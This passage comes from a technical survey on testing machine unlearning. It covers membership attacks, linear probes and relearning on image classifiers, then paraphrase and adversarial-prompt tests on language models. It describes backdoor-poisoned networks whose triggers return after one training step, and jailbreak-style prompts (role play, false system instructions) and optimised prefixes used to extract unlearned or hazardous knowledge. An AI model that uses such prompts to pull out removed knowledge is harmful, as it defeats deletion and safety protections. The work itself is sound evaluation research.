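| Ordinary examples | Recognition of perturbed copies | Information remains, if the rate is above the reference | Model retrained on the retain set |
| Examples with swapped labels | Targeted error | The confusion remains | Model retrained on the retain set |
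| All images with a backdoor trigger | Share of triggered images that get the attacker's label | The backdoor still works | Retrained model's rate, about 10% with ten equal classes |
| Data that lowers overall performance | Test accuracy or F1 | The damage is gone, though traces of the data may remain | Model retrained on the retain set |
| Images with stored random noise | Average match between the noise and the model's gradients | The model still depends on the noise | Zero |
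| Only the identified part of the poison | Accuracy on triggered images, with true labels | The repair worked | Model trained without any of the poison |
| Adversarial examples that made the model robust | Accuracy under attack | The removed data's benefit remains, if the score is above the reference | Model retrained on the retain set with the same procedure |

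## What do membership, relearning and representation tests add?

Accuracy on adversarial data depends only on the labels a model predicts, so a model that classifies a removed photograph correctly with 99% confidence scores the same as one that does so with 51% confidence. A model with a class masked from its output also scores the same as one that never learned the class. Other tests use the model's confidence, its hidden layers or how quickly it relearns the removed data.

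| Test | What the tester observes | Access needed | Retrained models needed | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership attack with one threshold | Loss or confidence on removed and unseen examples | Output probabilities | None to run it, some to interpret it | Extra confidence that doesn't change the label |
| U-LiRA | Confidence on one removed example | Output probabilities, and the data and code to rerun training and unlearning | Often over 100 | Traces of single examples that an average hides |
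| Distinguishing game | Any difference between an unlearned and a retrained model | Both models and the original | One per trial | Signs of unlearning itself, such as unusually low membership scores |
| Linear probe | What the hidden features can still separate | Hidden features and removed data | Several, for example five | Knowledge behind a masked output |
| Relearning | How fast the removed behaviour returns | Weights and some removed data | At least one | Knowledge behind an altered last layer |
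| Split-half test | How the hidden features of a group of examples relate | Hidden features, plus some retained and unseen examples | None | Traces too weak to see in one example |

### Why a single threshold flatters unlearning

In the simplest membership attack on an unlearned model, the tester records the model's loss on some forget images and some unseen test images, finds the loss threshold that best separates the two groups, and uses it to classify the remaining images. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

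A single threshold works badly because some images are much harder than others. Suppose retrained models' confidence scores for different images are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and unlearning leaves every removed image one point higher than retraining would. The best threshold is then right only 55% of the time, because a hard removed image still scores lower than an easy unseen one.

A tester who knows the usual scores for each image can do much better. If the score for one image varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold halfway between that image's two averages is right about 95% of the time. If unlearning raises half the scores and lowers the other half by a point, a single threshold for all images detects almost nothing, but a separate threshold for each image works as well as before.

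### U-LiRA

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore use a separate rule for each example. Their attack, U-LiRA (unlearning likelihood-ratio attack), works as follows:

1. Train many models on random samples of data that include the example, unlearn it from each, and record each model's score for it. The score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the correct label.
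2. Train many models without the example and record their scores for it.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each group of scores.
4. Compute the score on the model under test and choose the group in which that score is more likely.

For example, suppose the scores average 3 after unlearning and 1 in models that never trained on the example, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 2.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely after unlearning, so the attack gives a 73% probability that the model unlearned the example. If unlearning were exact, the two distributions would be the same and the attack would do no better than chance.

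Hayes and colleagues started from 256 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They made 40 unlearned models from each classifier, each time unlearning a different set of 200 images of one class, for a total of 10,240. They used half of these models to set the rules, with 128 models of each kind per image, and the other half as targets.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the single-threshold attack were both right over 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, including SCRUB, the single-threshold attack was right less than 55% of the time. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the single-threshold attack, so if the single-threshold attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The classifiers had only 73% test accuracy, partly because they trained on half the data. Better-trained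 models might leak less, because the attack exploits the difference between how a model treats training images and new ones.

The averages also hide differences between people. Every method made some of the removed images easier to identify as training data than before. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set, did the same to nearly 70% of the retained images in that class. Those images would belong to people who never asked for deletion, and a test that uses only forget images cannot detect this harm.

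A test result for one example in one model is still uncertain. Hayes and colleagues took an image that U-LiRA usually identified with over 90% probability and unlearned it in 100 models that differed only in the order of their training batches. U-LiRA was wrong on ten of them. It can also miss traces of the removed data if unlearning produces scores with two separate peaks, because a normal distribution fits those scores badly.

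### Membership results for 18 methods

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods, starting each from ten original models with different seeds. Seven of the methods came from the 2023 unlearning competition. Two of these, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, resisted the single-threshold attack most consistently. Masked Small Gradients combines gradients that lower the loss on the retain set with gradients that raise it on the forget set, resets the weights where the result is smallest, and then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose flips the small grids of weights in the network's image filters along their diagonal, then trains on the retain set.

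These are some of the results with the single-threshold attack on CIFAR-100, after removal of a random 10% of the training images:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 56% | 73% |
| Retrained | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Convolution Transpose | 53% | 53% | 49% |
| Masked Small Gradients | 38% | 38% | 50% |
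| Gradient ascent | 33% | 24% | 55% |

The attack compares forget images with test images in the same model, so it misses damage that affects both equally. It performed at chance level against Masked Small Gradients, which had lost 17 points of test accuracy compared with retraining. Gradient ascent did more damage, but the attack still did slightly better than chance because the model remained better on the forget images than on the test images.

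Cadet and colleagues then ran U-LiRA on the best methods, using 640 unlearned CIFAR-10 models, and report that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose both resisted it. This is better evidence than passing the simple attack. But they used a sixteenth as many models as Hayes and colleagues, so their estimated distributions are rougher, which makes the attack weaker.

The benchmark also shows how easily a membership attack can produce false positives. In retrained models, which had never trained on the forget set, the simple attack labelled the same 10% of forget images as forget images in all ten seeds. Random guessing would do this for about one image in a thousand. Some images are so easy that every model has a low loss on them.

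### Telling the unlearned model from the retrained one

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn the comparison with retraining into a game between an operator and an adversary:

1. The adversary chooses the training data, receives the original model and chooses the forget set.
2. The operator produces an unlearned model and a retrained model, and presents them in random order.
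3. The adversary guesses which is which.

Unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than random guessing. The adversary sees the parameters in one version of the game and can only query the two models in another.

Brimhall and colleagues played the adversary against four methods on CIFAR-10, using 128 random forget sets of each size. Their first score was the result of a membership attack. Their second, which closely resembles the perturbation test, measured how far a model's probabilities differ from the original model's on forget images with random noise added. The adversary guessed correctly over 60% of the time at every forget-set size, did better as the sets grew, and was always right when the operator removed a whole class.

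The unlearned model could often be identified because its membership score was lower than the retrained model's. Several methods aim to minimise this score, but the retrained model's score is not the minimum.

The score based on the original model is harder to interpret. An unlearned model starts from the original's parameters and tends to stay close to its behaviour, while a model retrained with a new seed differs for reasons unrelated to the forget set. An adversary can therefore win by recognising the original training run, even if no information about the removed data remains. Even SISA, an exact unlearning method, can score badly, because an adversary who can see the parameters will immediately recognise the shard models that a deletion left unchanged.

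Brimhall and colleagues also prove that the adversary can beat any deterministic unlearning method in the game if training is random, by running the method on the original model and checking which of the two candidates matches the result.

An adversary who kept the original model can learn who asked for deletion, even when unlearning is exact. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on linear models with fixed image features, where subtracting the removed images from stored sums gives exactly the retrained model. Each attack ranked images by how likely they were to be among the 250 deleted. U-LiRA, using only the new model, ranked a deleted image above an unseen one 50.1% of the time, which is chance. An attacker who compared each image's loss in the old and new models ranked a deleted image above another image 95.3% of the time, or 99.98% after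 a single deletion. The researchers deliberately overfit these models so that there would be something to leak.

### What the hidden layers still contain

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a model's outputs can rule out hidden knowledge. Their construction combines a retrained model and the original side by side in one network, and gives the original's features a weight of zero in the final layer. This network gives the same output as the retrained model on every input, including every adversarial example, but its hidden layer still contains everything the original learned. Someone who can only query the network gains nothing from this hidden knowledge, so it matters mainly if other people can see or fine-tune the weights.

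A linear probe looks for such knowledge. The tester freezes the hidden layers, trains a new last layer on all the data, including the removed class, and measures how well it recognises that class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, did this after removing one class from CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy with a linear probe | Difference from retrained model's probe |
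|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | +16.7 points |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned on random labels | 0% | 92.5% | +15.1 points |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | −2.6 points |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | −10.3 points |

Fine-tuning on random labels left the class almost as easy to recover as before. Gao and colleagues explain that the features of the removed images still form a tight cluster, but the last layer's weights for that class no longer point toward it. When they applied several unlearning methods to the last layer alone, accuracy on the removed class again fell to 0%, even though the hidden features had not changed.

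The retrained model's 77.4% has to be subtracted because it doesn't come from the removed images. Features a network learns from birds and ships also help to describe aeroplanes, so a new last layer can learn to recognise aeroplanes using them. Without this comparison, SCRUB's 74.8% would look like a serious failure to forget, even though it is slightly below the retrained model's score.

The reference also changes with the dataset. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on that class was 85.2% for the retrained model and 75.0% for the original. Unlearning with random labels gave 79.0%, below the reference, so the method that failed on CIFAR-10 would pass here. A probe's accuracy can evidently depend on more than what the model remembers, and testers should not draw conclusions from a single dataset.

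Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a more sensitive probe on a small network that had to forget the handwritten digit 3. They fitted one linear map from the unlearned network's last hidden features to the original's, and then applied the original's last layer. Fine-tuning on the retain set and retraining both gave 0% accuracy on 3s without the map. With it, the fine-tuned network recognised 84% and the retrained one 59%. Five retrained networks ranged from 47% to 71%, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the difference. The original network got 97%, so fine-tuning left about two thirds of the gap between the original and retrained networks:

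(0.841 − 0.586) / (0.971 − 0.586) ≈ 0.66

Deleting the output unit for the digit left the recovery rate at 97%, so the probe detects masking that no perturbed image could reveal. Edits that removed the directions most specific to 3s lowered recovery to between 11% and 19%, far below the rate for every retrained network, which is a sign of over-unlearning.

A good result in one layer doesn't guarantee one in the others. In the same experiment, after one of these edits, a linear probe could barely tell 3s from other digits at the edited layer, but a probe at the next layer could partly separate them again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every layer with retrained models.

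### Relearning

A relearning test trains the unlearned model on some of the removed data and measures how quickly the old behaviour returns. It can detect knowledge that a probe of one layer misses, because training can use what remains in any part of the network.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors. They poisoned 1% of the training images with one of three triggers, assumed that the operator had found 10% of the poisoned images, and edited the last layer to remove the directions that distinguish those from clean images. Editing the better of two layers for each network cut the attack's success rate from between 77% and 100% to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After the last-layer edit, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the rate back to 97%, 100% and 76% for the three triggers. A network that had never learned a backdoor stayed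 at 1% to 2% after the same step. An edit to a middle layer lasted slightly longer, about five steps.

This test needs the clean network for comparison. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted a new last layer to the edited network's features instead of running a training step, the layer recovered one trigger, a faint noise image blended into the photograph, with 100% success. But a new last layer also reached 58% on the clean network's features, so more than half of the apparent memory came from the new layer learning the trigger.

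Relearning is much less informative when the removed task is easy to learn from other data. After Bhattacharjee and colleagues refitted the last layer of the handwriting networks on all ten digits, the fine-tuned network recognised 97.7% of the 3s and the retrained one 95.3%. This gap was 2.4 points, compared with 25 under the linear map. Similarly, Gao and colleagues reject relearn time as a measure because a model can so easily regain its performance on a removed class.

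### A test that needs no retrained model

All the comparisons above that correct for what retraining would produce require retrained models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose to avoid this by testing whole groups of examples. Their idea is that examples used in training shape the parameters together, which should leave a statistical link between the model's responses to them. The test works as follows:

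1. Split a sample of the forget set into two random halves and record the model's hidden features for each image.
2. Pair the images in one half with those in the other and compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that is near zero for independent data. Repeat with 200 random pairings.
3. Do the same with images known to be in the retain set and with unseen images.
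4. Count unlearning as successful if the forget set's values are closer to the unseen images' values than to the retained images'.

To check the method, Zhang and colleagues applied it to retrained models, for which they knew the right answer. They removed 10% of CIFAR-10 and measured the F1 score for distinguishing groups of images used in training from groups that had been removed. With ResNet-18, the score was 0.88 for groups of 400 images and 0.97 for groups of 2,000. With a simpler network, it was only 0.61 and 0.82. The test is therefore better suited to large batches of deletions than to one person's request.

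The test may not measure dependence. The images have no natural pairing, and statisticians normally shuffle pairs to destroy any dependence between them. The differences in HSIC could instead come from how tightly the features cluster, which also changes with training. If so, the method may still separate the two groups, but a model's score could change because its features spread out, even if it had forgotten nothing.

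The final comparison is also lenient. A forget set passes if its values are even slightly closer to those of the unseen images than to the other reference, although under a retrained model they might be much closer. The references suit a random forget set, but if the operator removed a whole class, its features could differ from those of both groups simply because its images are of a different kind.

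### Is retraining the right target?

The main objection to retraining as the target is that a retrained model can still produce the output someone wanted gone. The retain set may contain the same information in other examples, or related examples may be enough for the model to reproduce it. In the backdoor experiment, retraining without the 10% of poisoned images that had been identified left the attack's success rate at 76% to 100%. Retraining did not solve the problem in the earlier tests with partly identified poison either.

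Gao and colleagues also treat retraining as a standard that unlearning can beat. They changed existing methods so that the last layer's weights for each class always equal the average features of that class, so forgetting has to happen in the hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, three of the five modified methods made the removed class harder to recover than retraining did. The best lowered the probe's accuracy to 31%, compared with 77% for the retrained model. But the unlearned model still recognised 13% of the removed class without a probe, while the retrained model recognised none. The unlearned model was also about three points less accurate on the other classes.

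For privacy, however, there are good reasons to keep the retrained model as the reference. A person who asks for deletion can expect the model to lose what it learned from their data, but not what it would have learned from everyone else's. Forcing the model below the retrained model's rate can also make the deleted examples stand out, much as low membership scores made the unlearned models identifiable in the distinguishing game.

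The choice of target therefore depends on why the data must be removed. If the goal is to repair the model, the better reference is a model that never learned the unwanted behaviour. The comparison must also include relearning, because the edited networks looked far better than the retrained ones until a single training step restored the backdoor. For a privacy request, removal fails if the recovery rate is well below or well above the retrained models' range.

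## Does the approach carry over to language models?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Testers can query one with text similar to the removed data, much as they test an image classifier with images similar to a removed photograph, but several parts of the image test have no obvious counterpart in text.

### What changes with text

An image forget set is a list of files, but with a language model the target is often a fact or a skill, such as a person's address or knowledge of a dangerous subject. The same address may appear in a directory, a court record and a forum post, so deleting one document doesn't remove it.

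Text also has no equivalent of the small numerical radius that limits changes to an image. A slightly brighter picture of an aeroplane still shows an aeroplane, but changing two letters turns "Where was she born?" into "When was she born?", which has a different answer. "What is her birthplace?" has the same answer as the first question but shares no words with it.

Retraining a large model as a reference is rarely feasible, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call it prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. SISA retrains only the part of a system that used the deleted data, but they consider it rarely practical too, because of its special training pipeline and storage needs.

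Researchers therefore often use facts that a model learned in a short fine-tuning stage. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Fine-tuning a public model on all the authors produces the original model, and fine-tuning the same public model on only the retained authors produces a reference that takes little compute to train.

References for knowledge from the main training stage are much rarer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They designed it to remove more than necessary, so the result isn't an exact reference for a smaller forget set, but it shows how a model that never learned a subject responds to attacks. The filtered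 models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

Even a retrained model may reproduce removed text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted exact copies of these passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. The researchers found near-duplicates in the training data for every such passage they checked. With a stricter filter, which removed any text sharing five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the model completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

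### Paraphrases in place of perturbed images

A reworded question is the closest equivalent, for a language model, to a noisy copy of a photograph. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question. The model must also fail when each paraphrase follows three random question-answer pairs from the retain set, which encourage it to answer. Another language model judges the answers, because the usual score, ROUGE, counts overlapping words and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

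Their dataset has 100 questions for the model to forget, covering five lesser-known historical topics. Using 15 paraphrases per question raised measured accuracy on these facts by 31 percentage points for the original 3-billion-parameter model and by up to 43 points after unlearning. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the same kind of scoring.

The target for this score may be above zero, because a model that never learned a fact can still guess it, and more attempts give it more chances. Fifteen paraphrases, each with and without the extra questions, make 30 attempts. If such a model has a 2% chance of guessing the fact each time, and the guesses are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Singh and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for specific names, dates and places, but they have no retrained model for measuring how much guessing remains.

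Singh and colleagues also measured how much of the removed knowledge came back after further fine-tuning. In the table, GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the removed text. KL-Div and their own method, JensUn, both train the model to give a fixed refusal.

| Method | Worst-case accuracy after unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated text | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
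|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |

The original model scored 76%. A model is unlikely to learn specific historical dates from unrelated text, so the first two methods had probably hidden much of the knowledge rather than removed it. With twice as many unlearning steps, JensUn stayed at 3% after both kinds of fine-tuning. However, JensUn trains on five paraphrases of each question, so its initial score may be low partly because it was trained for this kind of test. The unlearned model also refuses to answer, whereas a retrained model would probably guess.

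### Adversarial prompts

Other testers search for wording that makes the model reveal an answer. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, then applied four unlearning methods to the data on two of TOFU's fictional authors (40 questions). A second language model wrote eight types of prompts, including role play, claims of authority, false system instructions and passages to complete. When a prompt failed, this model rewrote it and tried again. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

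| Method | Forget Quality | Average attack success | Direct question | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Without unlearning, the average attack success was 87.5%. Forget Quality, TOFU's standard score, is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the retain-only reference, using the probabilities each assigns to correct and incorrect answers. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. With only 40 questions, the test is weak. At the usual 5% level, it detects a difference only if the gap between the two distributions reaches about 30 percentage points somewhere. The test also doesn't use the text the model writes.

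Direct questions, the simplest type of prompt, succeeded at least 77.5% of the time, so clever prompts alone don't explain the difference between the two scores. Forget Quality may have missed knowledge that a fairly ordinary question would have revealed.

The attack results are also incomplete, because Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the same attacks succeed on the retain-only reference. Some answers are easy to guess, such as Kuwait City for the birthplace of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The unlearned models would be close to the target if the reference scored 70%, but they would have kept most of what they should have lost if it scored 10%.

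The judge is also unreliable. A human annotator agreed with it on seven of ten answers. The judge gave 0.739 to an answer that got both parents' occupations wrong, and only 0.190 to one that revealed the correct fact. Its scores correlate strongly with word overlap (r = 0.924), but this is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because the wrong answer about the parents repeats most of the correct sentence. Retrying failed prompts can make such errors more likely. If the judge accepted 10% of wrong answers independently, five attempts would produce a false success 41% of the time.

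Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of 1,116 answers counted as leaks. They scored these answers by word overlap with reference answers instead of using the judge. The leak rate was 0% in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the reference answers stayed in English, even a correct answer in those languages would share almost no words with them. The low overall rate is therefore not good evidence that translation fails to recover the facts.

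### Tests that supply the answer

A prompt can supply information as well as draw out what a model has retained. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that optimises a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions and then puts it in front of every question. The attack had previously raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio, a set of just under 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

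Feng and colleagues compare the information in the prefix with the information in the answers. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the prefix can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so they estimate that 55% of the answers need

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The prefix is therefore long enough to contain the answers. The second figure is higher than necessary, because guessing already gets 25% right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits are enough to specify answers that are 55% correct. But the prefix's length doesn't show that it does contain the answers. An optimiser that saw fewer than ten questions had no direct access to the answers to the others, although the model it worked on might have supplied some.

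To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted. They used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model, then gave the prefix to the same model without this training. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a prefix can raise accuracy even when there is no unlearned knowledge to recover. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the prefix contained biological facts, since the prefix might have helped the model use what it already knew or handle the question format better.

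Fine-tuning can cause the same confusion. In an earlier study that Feng and colleagues discuss, fine-tuning on five retain-set examples raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, which looks like recovered memory. However, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU authors, and its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions whose answers it had never learned. Regularities in the invented biographies or practice with the format could explain this improvement, and either would look like surviving knowledge in a relearning test.

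A tester can check for this by running the same attack on a model that never learned the target. If a prefix raises the unlearned model's score by 25 points and the control's by 14, only the remaining 11 points suggest hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could serve as controls for biology.

### Results depend on the format

Feng and colleagues scored the same prefix attack on WMDP-Bio in two ways. Accuracy was 53.9%, close to the original model's, when the model chose a letter from A to D, and 26.3% when it had to produce the answer in words. Random guessing scores much higher with letters than with free text, so each format needs its own reference score.

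The format can also change which method looks better. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that would make a model give the correct answer. When the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, both RMU and NPO reduced the success rate slightly. When that letter had to be the most likely next token, both reduced it substantially. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU lowered the success rate and NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

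They propose two principles. A test should add as little information to the model as possible, and it should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They recommend three practices:

- Testers should state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.
- They should report leakage in several answer formats.
- They should use tests for memorisation as a strict yardstick. One such test divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. If a 10-token prompt produces a 30-token passage, the ratio is 3, and the prompt is unlikely to have supplied the whole passage.

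Feng and colleagues regard a high compression ratio as strong evidence that the information is present, but a low one as inconclusive. On WMDP-Bio, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Predictable text can also have a high ratio, so it is still useful to compare the result with that of a model that never learned the text.

### Forget sets that don't match the model's knowledge

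Someone who asks for deletion usually can't see what the model has learned about them. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study requests that leave out facts the model has learned or include facts it never learned. They chose 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five: learned and requested, learned but not requested, and requested but never learned. They then made the model unlearn the requested facts by raising its loss on them for 60 steps. The table shows the probability the model gave to the correct answers.

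| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Request with known facts only | Request with never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When unlearning targeted only facts the model knew, its knowledge of the facts left out of the unlearning fell about as much as its knowledge of unrelated authors. The drop was therefore mostly general damage, and the unlearning hardly spread to other facts about the same person. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved forgetting but did much more damage elsewhere. Kim and colleagues explain that the model has no specific memory of these facts to erase, so the updates disturb what it uses for other answers.

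Retraining would also keep the omitted facts, just as it kept the backdoor when the operator had found only part of the poison. Testing on facts the model never learned can make unlearning look more effective than it was, because the model would fail those questions whether or not unlearning worked.

To address this, Kim and colleagues question the model about the person, turn its claims into separate questions, and keep the answers it gives consistently. In their main TOFU experiment, 54% of the resulting forget set was still material the model had never learned, compared with 91% for a simpler method based on free recall.

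Testers should therefore check what the original model has learned before they apply unlearning. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, make this a condition of their tests on models that answer questions about images. The original must outscore the retain-only reference on the forget set by at least 0.15, and one benchmark failed with a gap of 0.13. They also check for duplicates, and found that another benchmark had 4,377 entries but only 1,175 distinct questions, so a random split left about half of the forget questions in the retain set.

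### Which parts of the image test transfer

Khan and colleagues come closest to the image test because they make a small change and compare the result with a retrained reference. They reordered the answer options of forgotten science questions. Unlearned models answered 25% of the reordered questions, compared with 6% for the retain-only reference. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 6% evidently isn't ordinary accuracy on a random selection of questions. The gap suggests some information survived, although the references cover only the fine-tuning stage.

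The comparison transfers well to language models. A tester can give the same paraphrases to unlearned and retrained models, count correct answers, and use several retrained models to measure chance variation. As with images, the tester has to search for prompts separately on each model.

Residual knowledge, the ratio of the two recognition rates, is harder to apply to language models because it depends on which paraphrases are used. If an unlearned model answers 30 of 100 paraphrases correctly and the reference answers 5, the ratio is 6. With more helpfully worded paraphrases, the counts might be 60 and 40, and the ratio 1.5. For images, the tester can specify the random noise exactly, but for text, researchers have not agreed on a distribution of paraphrases to sample from or a distance to replace the radius τ. The ratio will also often be undefined, because the reference may never guess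 a name or date correctly.
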